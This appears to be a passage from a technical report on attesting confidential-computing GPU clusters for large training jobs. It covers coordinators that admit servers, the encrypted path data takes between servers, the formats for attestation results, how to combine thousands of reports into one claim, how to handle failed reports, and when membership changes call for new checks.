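| What a hacked verifier can do | Admit false members to the whole job | Accept false peers on its own connections |

Pairwise attestation would not necessarily take much longer, because the servers could do their checks in parallel. It would mainly add work for the devices that sign the reports and, unless the verifiers can reuse earlier answers, for the chip makers' online services.

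Most jobs don't need a connection between every pair of servers. If 1,024 servers form a ring and each sends data only to the next, they need 1,024 connections and 2,048 checks, which is manageable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, may need many more connections. Each server in a ring also has information about only its two neighbors, so someone still has to assemble the full list of members.

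A coordinator is therefore the better choice for the example cluster. The customer can depend less on the coordinator if each certificate includes its supporting evidence, or a hash of that evidence. A server or an outside verifier could then repeat any check that looked doubtful.

### What existing coordinators cover

NVIDIA's design for confidential containers best matches the example's hardware because it supports Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode. The design's first general release was in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, and version 1.1.0 adds the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Each pod runs in its own confidential VM. Trustee, an open-source service, checks the CPU evidence, has NVIDIA's remote service check the GPU evidence, and then releases keys. NVIDIA describes a security policy inside the VM that blocks unauthorized commands from the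 host, including an administrator's attempt to open a command line.

This gives the customer a decision about each VM. NVIDIA does not list a roster for a job that spans several servers among the supported features, and it describes the open-source version as a way to run inference in a pod.

| System | Who checks the members | What a member receives | What the training job still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
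| NVIDIA's confidential containers | Trustee and NVIDIA's remote service | Keys and other secrets | Roster, ranks and rules for connections between servers |
| Contrast | Measured coordinator | Certificate for mutual TLS | GPU reference values, ranks and a fixed number of members |
| EnclaveX | Central service in a protected environment | Signing key, then the application's secrets | Roster and a test on several servers |

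Contrast has the most complete approach to membership. A customer who attests the coordinator and reads the manifest gets one statement about the whole deployment. A developer could plausibly combine Contrast with Trustee's GPU checks and add ranks to the certificates. None of this requires new hardware, unlike a fast encrypted path between GPUs on different servers.

### Why the network card cannot read GPU memory

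Large training clusters usually rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card moves data to or from memory without the CPU handling each transfer. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPUs by exposing their memory over PCIe, so the card can access it directly without an intermediate copy in the server's main memory (*GPU-Initiated Communication*, 2026).

Confidential mode is supposed to prevent the network card from reading protected GPU memory, because the operator controls the card and it would receive the weights and gradients in plaintext. The card cannot use the encrypted data in the bounce buffer either, because only the VM and the GPU have the session key.

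NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in its operations guide, and Asad and Grunseid report that turning on protection blocks it on Blackwell too. NVIDIA says direct transfers between PCIe devices also do not work in the container design, because a Linux interface cannot yet map the devices' memory.

Data for a GPU in another server has to take a detour through both CPUs:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and places it in the bounce buffer, and its VM decrypts it.
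2. The VM encrypts the data again, this time with a key that it shares with the receiving VM, and the network card sends it.
3. The receiving VM decrypts the data and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

The customer's software has to apply the second encryption itself. If it doesn't, the data crosses the operator's network in plaintext, even though the CPU–GPU links at both ends are encrypted.

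Asad and Grunseid did not measure this detour, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If each server holds a full copy of the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, the gradients on each server amount to 140 GB, or 17.5 GB for each of its eight GPUs. To add them up across many servers, each GPU has to send about twice its share, or 35 GB, and receive the same amount.

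With one 400-gigabit network card per GPU, the transfer would take about 0.7 seconds at full speed. Through a bounce buffer at 10 GB/s it would take 3.5 seconds, or 7 if sending and receiving share one CPU core, as Asad and Grunseid's description of the encryption suggests. Training software can hide part of this delay by sending gradients while the GPUs compute. The estimate also applies a speed from Blackwell GPUs to a Hopper cluster. Still, a five- to tenfold slowdown of the network would slow many jobs by more than the 10 to 13% overhead that protection added to training on a single server.

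### What TEE-IO on a network card would change

With TEE-IO, a VM could check a network card and then let it access private memory directly. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to become possible within the protected system once both the GPU and the network card support the TDISP protocol.

However, the PCIe encryption would end inside the card, so the card would handle plaintext and have to encrypt it again before sending it to another server. The card would therefore be part of the trusted computing base, and the verifier would need the card's report and proof that the card belongs to the right VM.

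Each compute tray in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has eight groups of ConnectX-9 network devices, with 32 separate PCIe functions in total, according to NVIDIA (2026). A rack with 18 trays would have 144 groups and 576 functions. One report per group would add 144 reports to the estimated 90 from the rack's CPUs and GPUs. If the VMs also had to accept each function separately, they would make 576 such decisions per rack.

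### Where to encrypt the traffic

| Place of encryption | Where the operator's network equipment handles plaintext | What must provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VM or application | Nowhere | VMs and GPUs, as before |
| Network card | In the cards | Network cards as well |
| Each network link | In the cards and every switch | Network cards and switches as well |

Encryption in the VM is the only safe choice for the Hopper cluster, since its GPUs do not support TEE-IO. On Asad and Grunseid's server, one core could encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s. Eight GPUs limited to 10 GB/s each could supply 80 GB/s, and encrypting that for the network would take only about six cores. The slow connection between the VM and its GPUs would remain the bottleneck.

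GPUs could also encrypt the data for one another, so that the VMs would only pass it on. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) notes that this is difficult because AES-GCM computes its authentication tag largely in sequence, whereas GPUs get their speed from doing many calculations at once.

Encrypting in the network card would take the work off the CPU, and many cards have hardware for it. But whoever controls the card's firmware can read the data before it is encrypted, and if the card's keys come from the operator's management software, the operator can decrypt the traffic. Link encryption protects against someone who taps a cable but gives little protection against the operator, whose switches handle the plaintext and usually provide no attestation evidence.

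There appear to be no public measurements of any of these options between confidential GPU servers. The NVLink results are a poor substitute because NVLink has its own encryption hardware and does not route data through the CPUs.

The customer also has to check that the encryption covers the training data. Service meshes encrypt ordinary network traffic between pods, but RDMA bypasses the operating system's network software. The certificates could therefore protect the job's control messages while the gradients travel unencrypted over a separate network.

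### Network cards and DPUs that can attest

According to NVIDIA, the reference design for the GB200 NVL72 used ConnectX-7 network cards and BlueField-3 DPUs, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 replaces them with ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4. NVIDIA's list of devices that support attestation includes all of these except BlueField-4, so a customer would have to ask whether BlueField-4 supports it.

This evidence normally goes to the operator. For a tenant to use it, the operator would have to pass on signed reports that include the tenant's nonce, or assign the device to the tenant's VM. Even then, a valid DPU report might show only that the DPU runs the operator's software, as intended. The tenant would also need a reference value for that software and a reason to trust it. These steps are necessary only if the cards or DPUs handle plaintext or encryption keys.

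### The largest scale shown so far

The largest confidential training run with published measurements appears to be Asad and Grunseid's, which used eight B200 GPUs in one server. The example cluster has 1,024 times as many GPUs. Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX with a single H200. Targon verifies many rented servers separately but does not combine them into one training job. Cloud providers or AI companies may have done larger runs without publishing them.

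NVIDIA also publishes signed test results for its recommended Vera Rubin configuration, including a transfer test across several trays that reached about 745 GB/s over NVLink. The signature covers results from a reference cluster, so it is not evidence of what a particular customer's servers are running. The speed applies to NVLink within a rack, not to the scale-out network.

A customer who plans a job on 1,024 servers should therefore ask for a trial on two servers, which would include the detour through the CPUs that no single-server test can measure. A second trial on perhaps 64 servers would show how the delays grow with the number of servers and whether the coordinator can handle many admissions at once.

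### An unlisted server

A machine without a certificate cannot join, because the members refuse its connections. An extra server with a genuine processor and the approved image is harder to exclude. Its measurements are correct, so only the list of device identities keeps it out. The list works only with CPU reports signed by chip-specific keys, which rules out AMD's VLEK.

The customer also needs a trustworthy way to compile the list. Edgeless Systems warns users to read processor identities with physical access to the machine, because a remote connection could already lead to an attacker's hardware. For 1,024 servers, someone would have to visit each one or rely on the manufacturer's records.

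An attacker can also attempt a relay attack, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Sardar (2026) examined seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a TLS connection and classed the existing systems that use them, including Contrast, as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven prevented relay attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) instead treats designs that bind the server's certificate as robust. Sardar's list of vulnerable methods includes one that binds a nonce and the server's public key, so a customer should not assume that such a binding is enough.

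In the admission procedure above, relayed evidence alone should not get a server into the job, because the certificate works only with a private key held in the attested VM. Secrets that the coordinator sends during admission are more exposed, so it should encrypt them with the VM's attested public key. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a further safeguard, TLSLatch, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch verifies that the server's one-time key for a TLS session came from inside the protected VM and holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

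*TEE Anchor* adds proof of which organization a machine belongs to. This helps a customer who trusts the operator but fears that someone will redirect the connection. It does not help against a dishonest operator, whose machines would all pass.

### A member that forwards data

A certificate shows that a server ran approved software when it joined, but it does not stop that software from sending data elsewhere. The training program might upload error logs that contain training examples, or a hidden function might send part of the computation to GPUs outside the job. In the second case, the statement "this job ran only on these 8,192 GPUs" would be false even though every listed server had passed attestation.

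The measured image therefore has to include a firewall that blocks every outgoing connection except those in the manifest. Contrast can route chosen outgoing connections through its encrypted mesh, but the customer should test whether other connections can still get out. The firewall also has to cover RDMA, which can bypass ordinary network rules.

Some outgoing traffic is unavoidable, such as saved copies of the model (checkpoints). The VM should encrypt checkpoints with a key that the operator doesn't have. A reviewer also needs to read the source code behind the image, because a firewall cannot distinguish a checkpoint from data for a hidden partner in permitted uploads.

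### A compromised coordinator

An attacker who controls the coordinator can issue a valid certificate to any machine. Running several coordinators does not solve this, because an attacker needs to break into only one of them. Edgeless Systems recommends at least three copies of Contrast's coordinator so that the service can recover after a restart. A new copy attests itself to a working one and receives the secret seed and the credentials for issuing certificates.

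Key holders can also do damage. Contrast derives the key that signs its manifest history from the seed, which anyone with the recovery key can decrypt. If the manifest lists several keys for authorizing updates, any one of them can authorize an update. If a job is meant to be verifiable without trusting the operator, the operator should hold none of these keys. The customer can also disable updates, but any change to the list of servers would then require a new deployment.

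Attesting the coordinator protects against altered software, but not against a flaw in the approved version, so the coordinator should also send the evidence for every certificate to a second verifier that the operator does not control. That verifier can check that each of the 1,024 roster entries is supported by 13 valid reports. The members then need to confirm that they all received the same roster, because a hacked coordinator could send a valid roster to the verifier and a different one to the servers.

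## Combining the results into one claim

After the coordinator has admitted all 1,024 servers, the customer has thousands of separate results. A relying party deciding whether to release model weights or accept an operator's declaration usually wants a single claim. Whoever writes that claim has to leave out some details, and the relying party has to trust the writer about them.

### The draft format for one server

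The most developed format for a joint result covers a single server. Kostal and colleagues from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA revised it in July 2026 for Intel TDX VMs with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure. It has no formal standing yet, because they submitted it as individuals and no IETF group had adopted it as of May.

The result is a signed token with one entry for the CPU platform, one for the VM's boot process and operating system, and one for each GPU. Each entry separates what the device reported, such as the CPU's launch measurement, from what the verifier concluded, such as a finding that the platform is out of date. The VM's entry also contains a public key that the relying party can use to encrypt secrets for the VM. Each GPU's entry has a purpose field, so nobody can pass off a result from the operator's own infrastructure checks as one meant for a tenant.

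Several fields apply to the token as a whole:

- The overall status summarizes the entries.
- The field `ear_all_submods_bound` shows whether all the parts provably belong together. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown".
- The time fields show when the verifier issued the token and when it expires.
- The verifier field gives the verifier's identity and software version.
- An optional field holds the raw evidence, so that another verifier can repeat the check.

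The status words come from *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). A verifier gives each aspect of a device, such as its hardware or software, a number that falls into one of four tiers. "Affirming" means the verifier vouches for that aspect, "warning" means it has concerns, "contraindicated" means it considers the device untrustworthy, and "none" means it makes no judgement. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the general format that the server profile builds on. In this format, the overall status can be no better than that of the worst entry.

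Kostal and colleagues add that the relying party should release secrets only if the verifier has found every component trustworthy and bound to the others. This rule makes sense for model weights, since one bad GPU can leak whatever it receives.

Two assumptions limit the format. The set of devices has to stay the same after the check, so adding a GPU to a running VM invalidates the result. GPUs also must not pass on the secrets they receive or share confidential data over NVLink. This second assumption holds for a server that runs a separate copy of a small model on each GPU, but not for the example cluster, where GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink in every training step. The format also has no entries for NVSwitches, which handle this data unencrypted on Hopper.

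Fossati and colleagues offer an optional topology field that lists which devices report through which others, but not which GPU connects to which switch. A profile for Protected PCIe would need switch entries and a separate field for the NVLink connections.

### Reading the sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a sample token for a server with one GPU. Its overall status and all three entries are "affirming", and its parts are bound, but the details are less reassuring.

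| Entry | Status | Details in the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| CPU platform | Affirming | Out of date, with two Intel security advisories |
| VM | Affirming | Code-signing enforcement off, so unsigned programs can load |
| GPU | Affirming | No reference values for the fuses and some of the firmware |

The GPU entry groups measurements as matched, mismatched or unmatched. Matched measurements agree with NVIDIA's reference values, mismatched ones differ from them, and unmatched ones have no reference value. The sample has two matched measurements, two unmatched and none mismatched. A cautious verifier would reject the GPU until it had the missing reference values.

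The sample follows the rule about the worst entry, since the verifier rated every aspect as affirming. It did so because its policy treated an outdated platform and two unknown measurements as acceptable. Voit and colleagues require the verifier to assign the worst tier that applies, but the verifier's policy determines which tiers apply. Their scale includes a value in the "none" tier for evidence with elements that the verifier cannot evaluate, but the sample doesn't use it.

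The summary may also not show that the verifier left something unjudged. In an example from Fossati and colleagues, a protected VM on an Arm processor is rated "affirming" although the verifier judged only its identity. The verifier might not have reference values for the VM's software, and Fossati and colleagues leave the relying party to complete the appraisal.

The server token is only an illustration, with an issue date in October 2022, three years before it becomes valid. It isn't evidence of how strict Microsoft's or Intel's verifiers are in practice. But Intel publishes a similar sample for its existing service, in which the GPU result is "true" although the CPU platform is out of date, with six advisories. Intel describes this GPU result as the main field to check for a pass or fail, but it covers only the GPUs, so a customer who checked nothing else would accept any CPU platform.

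"Affirming" therefore means "passed this policy", so the reader needs the policy to understand the result. The sample identifies the CPU policy only by the name `tdx-default-v1`, which could stay the same even if the rules changed. For the VM policy, the sample also gives a hash, which is better because any change to the rules would change it.

The "bound" field has the same weakness. Kostal and colleagues do not specify what proof justifies "true", so a verifier might base it on a session key or only on a shared nonce, which is much weaker. General-purpose software might also read "affirming" and skip "bound: false", because the base format does not define the field and Fossati and colleagues require receivers to ignore fields they don't recognize. A relying party should check the field explicitly and find out how the verifier established its value.

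### A flat list or a hierarchy

The format covers only one server, and so does a request to Intel's service. Attesting the example cluster requires at least 1,024 such results, plus checks of the switches.

The simplest way to combine the results is a flat list. One verifier checks all 13,312 reports, writes a line for each device and signs the whole list. The signature proves that this verifier reached these verdicts and that nobody has changed or removed a line since. If the verifier signed each line separately, the operator could drop the failures and hand over the rest. The reader has to trust only the verifier, and can compare the list with the job manifest to see whether a device is missing.

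A hierarchy divides the work among servers, racks and the cluster. The lead attester in Birkholz and colleagues' architecture is the model for this. Sun and colleagues give a precise format for a single server. The lead attester signs its own measurements and a 48-byte hash of each device's report. The full reports travel alongside in their original form. The verifier then works through both layers:

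1. It checks the lead attester's certificate, signature, nonce and measurements.
2. It recomputes the hash of every device report and compares it with the signed hash.
3. It checks each device's own signature and confirms that the report contains the same nonce.
4. It compares each device's identity with the one expected in that position.

The verifier must do more than recompute the hashes, because an untrusted program collects the reports and the lead attester signs whatever hashes that program supplies. An attacker with the lead attester's key could forge the hashes, the labels and the lead's own measurements, but could not forge reports from devices whose keys were still safe.

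In the example cluster, the VM on each server already does something similar when it puts a hash of the device evidence in its CPU report. The customer could divide the 1,024 servers into 32 groups of 32. Each group's head would sign the hashes of its servers' bundles, and the coordinator would sign the hashes from the 32 heads. Sun and colleagues specify only the server level, so the customer would have to design the two upper levels.

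The strength of a hierarchy's claim depends on whether the heads forward the full evidence or only their verdicts. With the full evidence, the final verifier can repeat every check, so a dishonest head can do little more than drop or mislabel reports. If the heads send only verdicts, the top signature proves only that 32 heads reported success, and the reader has to trust them all. A single dishonest head could then approve 32 bad servers containing 256 GPUs.

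### Collective attestation from device swarms

Researchers have taken this delegation further with collective attestation, also known as swarm attestation, in which large groups of small devices, such as sensors, check one another. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes the usual method, which arranges the devices in a tree with the verifier at the root. Each device checks the devices directly below it and sends a combined report to the one above.

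SEDA, the first protocol of this kind, could let a central verifier assess a million devices in seconds, according to *SEDAT* (2021). *ERASMUS* (2017) explains that the detail reaching the verifier can range from a single yes or no for the whole swarm to the state of every device and the layout of the network.

If the top result contains only combined verdicts, it proves that a favorable answer came up the tree, but the reader has to trust every device that had others below it, because a compromised one could report its whole branch as healthy. Some variants of LISA, another swarm protocol, avoid this by forwarding each device's report to the verifier without combining them. The verifier then has to check every report, which removes most of the saving from combining them.

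Trees also tolerate faults poorly. *Remote Attestation* (2021) notes that rebuilding a tree takes a lot of resources when the network keeps changing. A data center's network is much more stable, but a server that crashed during the check would still cut off everything below it in the tree.

These protocols would need considerable adaptation. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) groups them by the security hardware they use, such as SMART and Arm TrustZone, which are designs for small or embedded devices. A GPU cannot check its neighbors' certificates and reference values, so the confidential VMs would have to do it. The approach makes sense when there are too many devices for a central verifier to handle, but 13,312 reports are relatively few.

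### A hash tree for later audits

A relying party may want a short result now and the option of checking it later. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, provides both. The verifier hashes each report, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = SHA-384(left hash ‖ right hash)

It repeats this until one 48-byte hash, the root, remains, and then signs the root. Changing any report would change the root.

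If an auditor asks about one GPU six months later, the archive supplies that GPU's report and the neighboring hashes along the path to the root. For 13,312 reports, there are at most 14 such hashes, totaling 672 bytes. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. A match proves that the report was in the set when the verifier signed.

The root does not prove that the report is valid, since a verifier can also build a tree from invalid reports. To judge the report without trusting the verifier's verdict, the auditor has to check the device's signature and measurements. The reader still has to trust the verifier for any report that nobody rechecks. Each device in the manifest also needs a fixed place in the tree, so that a missing report leaves a visible gap.

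Spot checks are likely to find widespread problems but not isolated ones. If 1% of the reports were bad, a random sample of 300 would include at least one bad report about 95% of the time. If only one of the 13,312 reports were bad, the sample would include it about 2% of the time. The archive also has to keep the reports, because nobody can reconstruct them from the root.

| Design | What the top signature proves | Whom the reader trusts |
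|---|---|---|
| Flat list | The verifier reached these verdicts | The verifier |
| Hierarchy passing up evidence | The reports are the ones the lead attester signed for | Whoever checks the device reports |
| Hierarchy passing up verdicts | The group heads reported these results | The top signer and every group head |
| Swarm | A combined answer came up the tree | Every device with others below it |
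| Hash tree | These reports were in the set at signing | Nobody for rechecked reports, the verifier for the rest |

### The work of checking 13,312 reports

Whether the customer needs to delegate checks depends on how much work they involve. The amount of data is modest. An AMD report is 1,184 bytes, and the 64 hashes in a GPU report would be 3,072 bytes at 48 bytes each. Certificates add several kilobytes. At an assumed 10 KB per report, the cluster would produce about 133 MB of evidence, which a 1-gigabit connection can transfer in just over a second. A list with only one 48-byte hash per report would be 639 KB.

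Certificate checks are a larger burden. The sample token from Kostal and colleagues records the status of 12 certificates for one GPU, with four each for the GPU's own chain, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest. At that rate, 8,192 GPUs need 98,304 status checks, and the switches would add 49,152 if each also needed 12.

Most of these checks are repeats, because GPUs with the same driver and VBIOS use the same manifests, and the upper certificates in the GPUs' own chains are also largely the same. Gu and colleagues list two certificates that come from the GPU itself. If only those two differ between GPUs, the verifier needs about 16,400 lookups for the GPUs instead of 98,304. At 100 lookups per second, that would take about 3 minutes instead of 16. One download of Intel's revocation lists covers all 1,024 CPUs.

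The best evidence on computing time comes from *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which combines an AMD confidential VM's report with a TPM's by putting one inside the other. Verification took 7 milliseconds for the AMD report, 11 for the TPM report and 16 for the combined one. If each of the cluster's reports took 7 to 16 milliseconds, checking them all would take 93 to 213 seconds on one processor core, or 1.5 to 3.3 seconds on 64.

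Shang and colleagues also tested their server with many simultaneous requests by simulating more than 10,000 TPM nodes. Attestation took at most 1.2 seconds per request, and the server spent less than 0.3 milliseconds on average verifying each report. Elsewhere they give the processing time for a TPM report as about 300 milliseconds, a thousand times as long. They probably meant 300 microseconds, because they say in the same passage that AMD reports take longer than TPM reports, at about 1 millisecond. The test included no GPUs, so it supports the general scale of the estimate but not the exact figures.

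Attestation was slower in a test with a real GPU, but still manageable. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) needed between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds to obtain a TDX quote and an H100 attestation token through NVIDIA's remote service. At one second each, attesting 8,192 GPUs one after another would take more than two hours. If all 1,024 servers worked in parallel and each checked its eight GPUs in turn, it would take about 8 seconds, provided NVIDIA's service could handle that many requests at once.

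One central verifier can therefore check every report, though online certificate services are the most likely bottleneck. The customer has little reason to accept the weaker guarantee of swarm attestation or to rely on verdicts from group heads. A sensible design would have the verifier check everything, keep the full list, and sign a short claim containing the root of a hash tree over the evidence.

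### What to do when some reports fail

Failures are harder to handle than the workload. If each of 13,312 reports independently has a 99.99% chance of passing, a healthy cluster passes a strict check, which requires every report to pass, only about one time in four (0.9999^13,312 ≈ 0.26). On average, 1.33 reports fail. For a 99% chance of a clean result on the first attempt, no more than about one report in 1.3 million could fail.

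If faults are temporary and a second request is as likely to succeed as the first, retrying only the failed reports raises the chance of a complete set to 99.99%. But retries do not fix a broken GPU or outdated firmware. Real failures are also not independent. If NVIDIA revoked a manifest certificate, for example, thousands of GPUs would fail together. For the same average failure rate, this clustering makes a complete set more likely, but when failures do occur, many more reports fail at once.

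The customer can respond to lasting failures in three ways.

Requiring every report to pass gives the clearest claim. It matches the all-or-nothing rule for a single server, and the reader doesn't need to judge any exceptions. But one broken switch can hold up 8,192 GPUs.

Naming the failed servers and excluding them keeps the claim exact without stopping the job. If any GPU or switch fails, the verifier has to exclude the whole server, because Protected PCIe requires all eight GPUs and all four switches. With 1,030 servers, six of them spare, the chance that at least 1,024 pass is above 99.9%. The coordinator then fills the roster from the servers that passed. It must not give a failed server a certificate, or that server could keep exchanging gradients while the claim lists it as excluded. The claim should also give the reason for each failure, since a timeout is much less suspicious than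 unknown firmware.

With a threshold, the job can start if, for example, 99.9% of the reports pass. That would allow 13 unidentified failures. If all 13 were CPU reports, 13 servers with a total of 104 GPUs could be running any software, and one such server might be enough to copy the model. An operator would also know in advance how many devices could fail without consequences. A threshold is useful for monitoring the general health of a cluster, but it cannot support a claim that contains the word "only".

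The best rule for the example cluster is to exclude servers by name and keep a few spares. The customer then receives 13,312 passing reports and a short list of the servers that did not take part.

### Adding the data and the model to the claim

Even a perfect set of reports covers only the hardware and software. An inspector may also want to know which data the job used and which model it produced. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that provides this kind of evidence, which they call property attestation, for training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference.

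For training, measured software in the confidential VM hashes the dataset, the settings, the model architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into units) and the finished model. The CPU's report includes these hashes and the GPU's attestation result. A verifier can then conclude that this training program produced this model from this data, without seeing the data or the model.

Large datasets complicate the hashing. They may not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an untrusted disk in random order. An ordinary hash would depend on that order, and hashing the whole dataset beforehand would leave the operator time to change it. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record as the program reads it, together with its position in the dataset, and multiply the results:

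fingerprint = h(record 1 ‖ 1) × h(record 2 ‖ 2) × … mod q

Here q is a large prime number. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the verifier can compare the fingerprint with a reference value no matter how the program shuffled the records. If the operator swapped two records on the disk, their positions would no longer match and the fingerprint would change.

In a test that trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the measurements added about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory. Reading the records from disk added 24 minutes.

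The test used one VM and one GPU. In principle, 1,024 servers could each compute a fingerprint of their share of the data, and the verifier could multiply these to get a fingerprint of the whole dataset. This would not prove that the servers combined their gradients correctly or that none of them tampered with the training. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work and exclude physical attacks. For the example cluster, a record of the data and the finished model would therefore be a useful addition to the claim, but the customer cannot buy one yet.

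### A model claim for the example cluster

Suppose the operator offered 1,030 servers, two failed and four remained as spares. The verifier's claim could contain the following fields.

| Field | Entry | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Job number and hash of the manifest | Compare the hash with that of the approved manifest |
| Members | 1,024 servers, 8,192 GPUs and 4,096 switches, with a hash of the roster | Look for missing or duplicate devices |
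| Excluded servers | Two failed servers with reasons, and four spares | Confirm that none of them is on the roster |
| Software | Root hash of the training image | Rebuild the image from source and compare |
| Policy | Hash of the complete policy | Read the rules behind "passed" |
| Results | 13,312 passed, none missing | Compare the number with the manifest |
| Exceptions | Every outdated platform or unmatched measurement that the policy allowed | Decide whether to accept them |
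| Binding | The method used for each kind of connection | Judge how strong the proof is |
| Freshness | The reader's nonce, and the times of the oldest and newest reports | Reject old evidence |
| Expiry | Latest time at which a reader may accept the claim | Ask for a new claim after that |
| Evidence | Root of the hash tree and location of the archive | Recheck any report |
| Outside the claim | Network cards, storage and physical attacks | Look for other evidence |
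| Verifier | Identity, software version, its own attestation and its signature | Decide whether to trust it |

The "binding" field replaces a plain "true" with a description. It would name the session key for the connection between CPU and GPU, the topology check for NVLink, and the coordinator's certificates for the network between servers. If a verifier had only a shared nonce, it would have to record that here.

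The exceptions need their own field because a total of 13,312 passes could otherwise hide the problems in the sample token. If the policy allowed 40 outdated CPU platforms, the claim would name the 40 servers and list the advisories. A customer might accept a flaw that requires an unusual setting and reject one that lets the host read the VM's memory.

Freshness requires care because a new result can rest on old evidence. Fossati and colleagues distinguish the nonce that the verifier returns with its result from the nonce in the device's report. A verifier could answer today's request with a judgement of last week's reports, and the nonce on the result would still be correct. Listing thousands of separate nonces would make the claim unwieldy. The verifier could instead derive each server's nonce from the one the reader supplied:

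server nonce = SHA-256(reader's nonce ‖ server number)

The reader, or an auditor with access to the archive, can then recompute the nonce for any server and check that the server's reports contain it. The nonce is 32 bytes, the same size as those in Intel's GPU samples, and the VM can include it in the hash that goes into the CPU report.

Not every reader should receive the archive. Sun and colleagues warn that device identities, firmware versions and machine layout can be sensitive, and they advise verifiers to disclose only the result a relying party needs. The verifier could send the short claim to everyone and open the archive only to the customer and an agreed auditor. The auditor can use the hash tree root in the claim to confirm that the archive holds the same evidence the other readers relied on.

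## Keeping the claim valid while hardware fails and firmware changes

The claim describes the example cluster as it was when its 1,024 servers signed their reports, but the training run may continue for weeks afterwards. During that time GPUs break, the operator swaps servers and chip makers publish security fixes. The customer needs to know which changes invalidate an earlier check and how often to repeat the checks.

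### What a second check can and cannot detect

Much of a renewed report repeats the old one. A VM's launch measurement stays fixed while the VM runs, and the GPU measures its firmware at startup. An attacker who takes over the training program through a memory bug changes neither measurement, so the next report has the same hashes. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack on a GPU program, in which an oversized input overwrites a return address and redirects the program to code the attacker chooses. Their defense traces which paths the CPU and GPU code actually take. They built it for a small embedded board and assume that the operating system and drivers are sound, so a training cluster cannot use it yet.

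A renewal is still useful because it shows that the VM still has its private key, that the same GPUs are attached in the right mode, and that no chip maker has since revoked a certificate or found a flaw in the installed versions.

| Change | What the old check no longer supports | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training program crashes, VM keeps running | Nothing | No new reports |
| GPU reset | The session key between VM and GPU | All 13 reports from that server |
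| Server replaced | The member list | 13 reports from the new server and a new roster |
| New GPU driver | The VM image and the driver's reference values | New manifest, then 13 reports per server |
| New GPU firmware | The firmware measurements and the attestation key | New reference values, then 13 reports per server |
| Certificate revoked | Every report that depends on it | A new verdict, and usually a replacement |
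| Vulnerability published | The verdict "up to date" | A new verdict now, and new reports after the fix |

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, so a firmware update can change the key. The job manifest should therefore list each GPU by its permanent identity key. Otherwise, every update would make 8,192 known GPUs appear unknown.

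Repairs can have a similar effect. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses in the chip, which changes the measurements. In an advisory, NVIDIA warns that such a GPU may fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05, although nobody has tampered with it. A customer who pinned an older driver version at the start of the job might have to reject a repaired GPU or approve a new image for all 1,024 servers.

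Revocation also takes time to reach the verifier. NVIDIA's service returns a status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate, and each response has a validity interval, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. A verifier that stores a "good" response until it expires will miss any revocation before then. It can avoid this by putting a nonce in its request, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a result field that shows whether the nonce came back. Another field shows whether a certificate is on hold, which is a revocation the issuer can reverse. The customer's policy has to cover holds, and the cautious choice is to suspend the server until the hold ends.

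### How often the membership changes

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 63 servers with Blackwell GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days in 2025.

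| Cluster | Reported rate | Scaled to 1,024 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 3.9 a day |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.4 a day |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 6.6 a day |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 5.0 a day |

The scaling assumes eight GPUs per server and the same failure rate for every server. The second assumption is doubtful, because Meta's rate per server is almost three times as high at 100,000 GPUs as at 32,000. Lablup's rate is based on only 17 events. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an older figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean about one failure an hour on the example cluster. A reasonable planning range is two to seven interruptions a day, or 70 to 200 a month.

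Some interruptions leave the membership unchanged. In Lablup's cluster, eight of the 17 failures required a GPU reset or a server reboot, and in two more the machine was unreachable. If that share is typical, somewhat more than half of all interruptions require new reports from at least one server.

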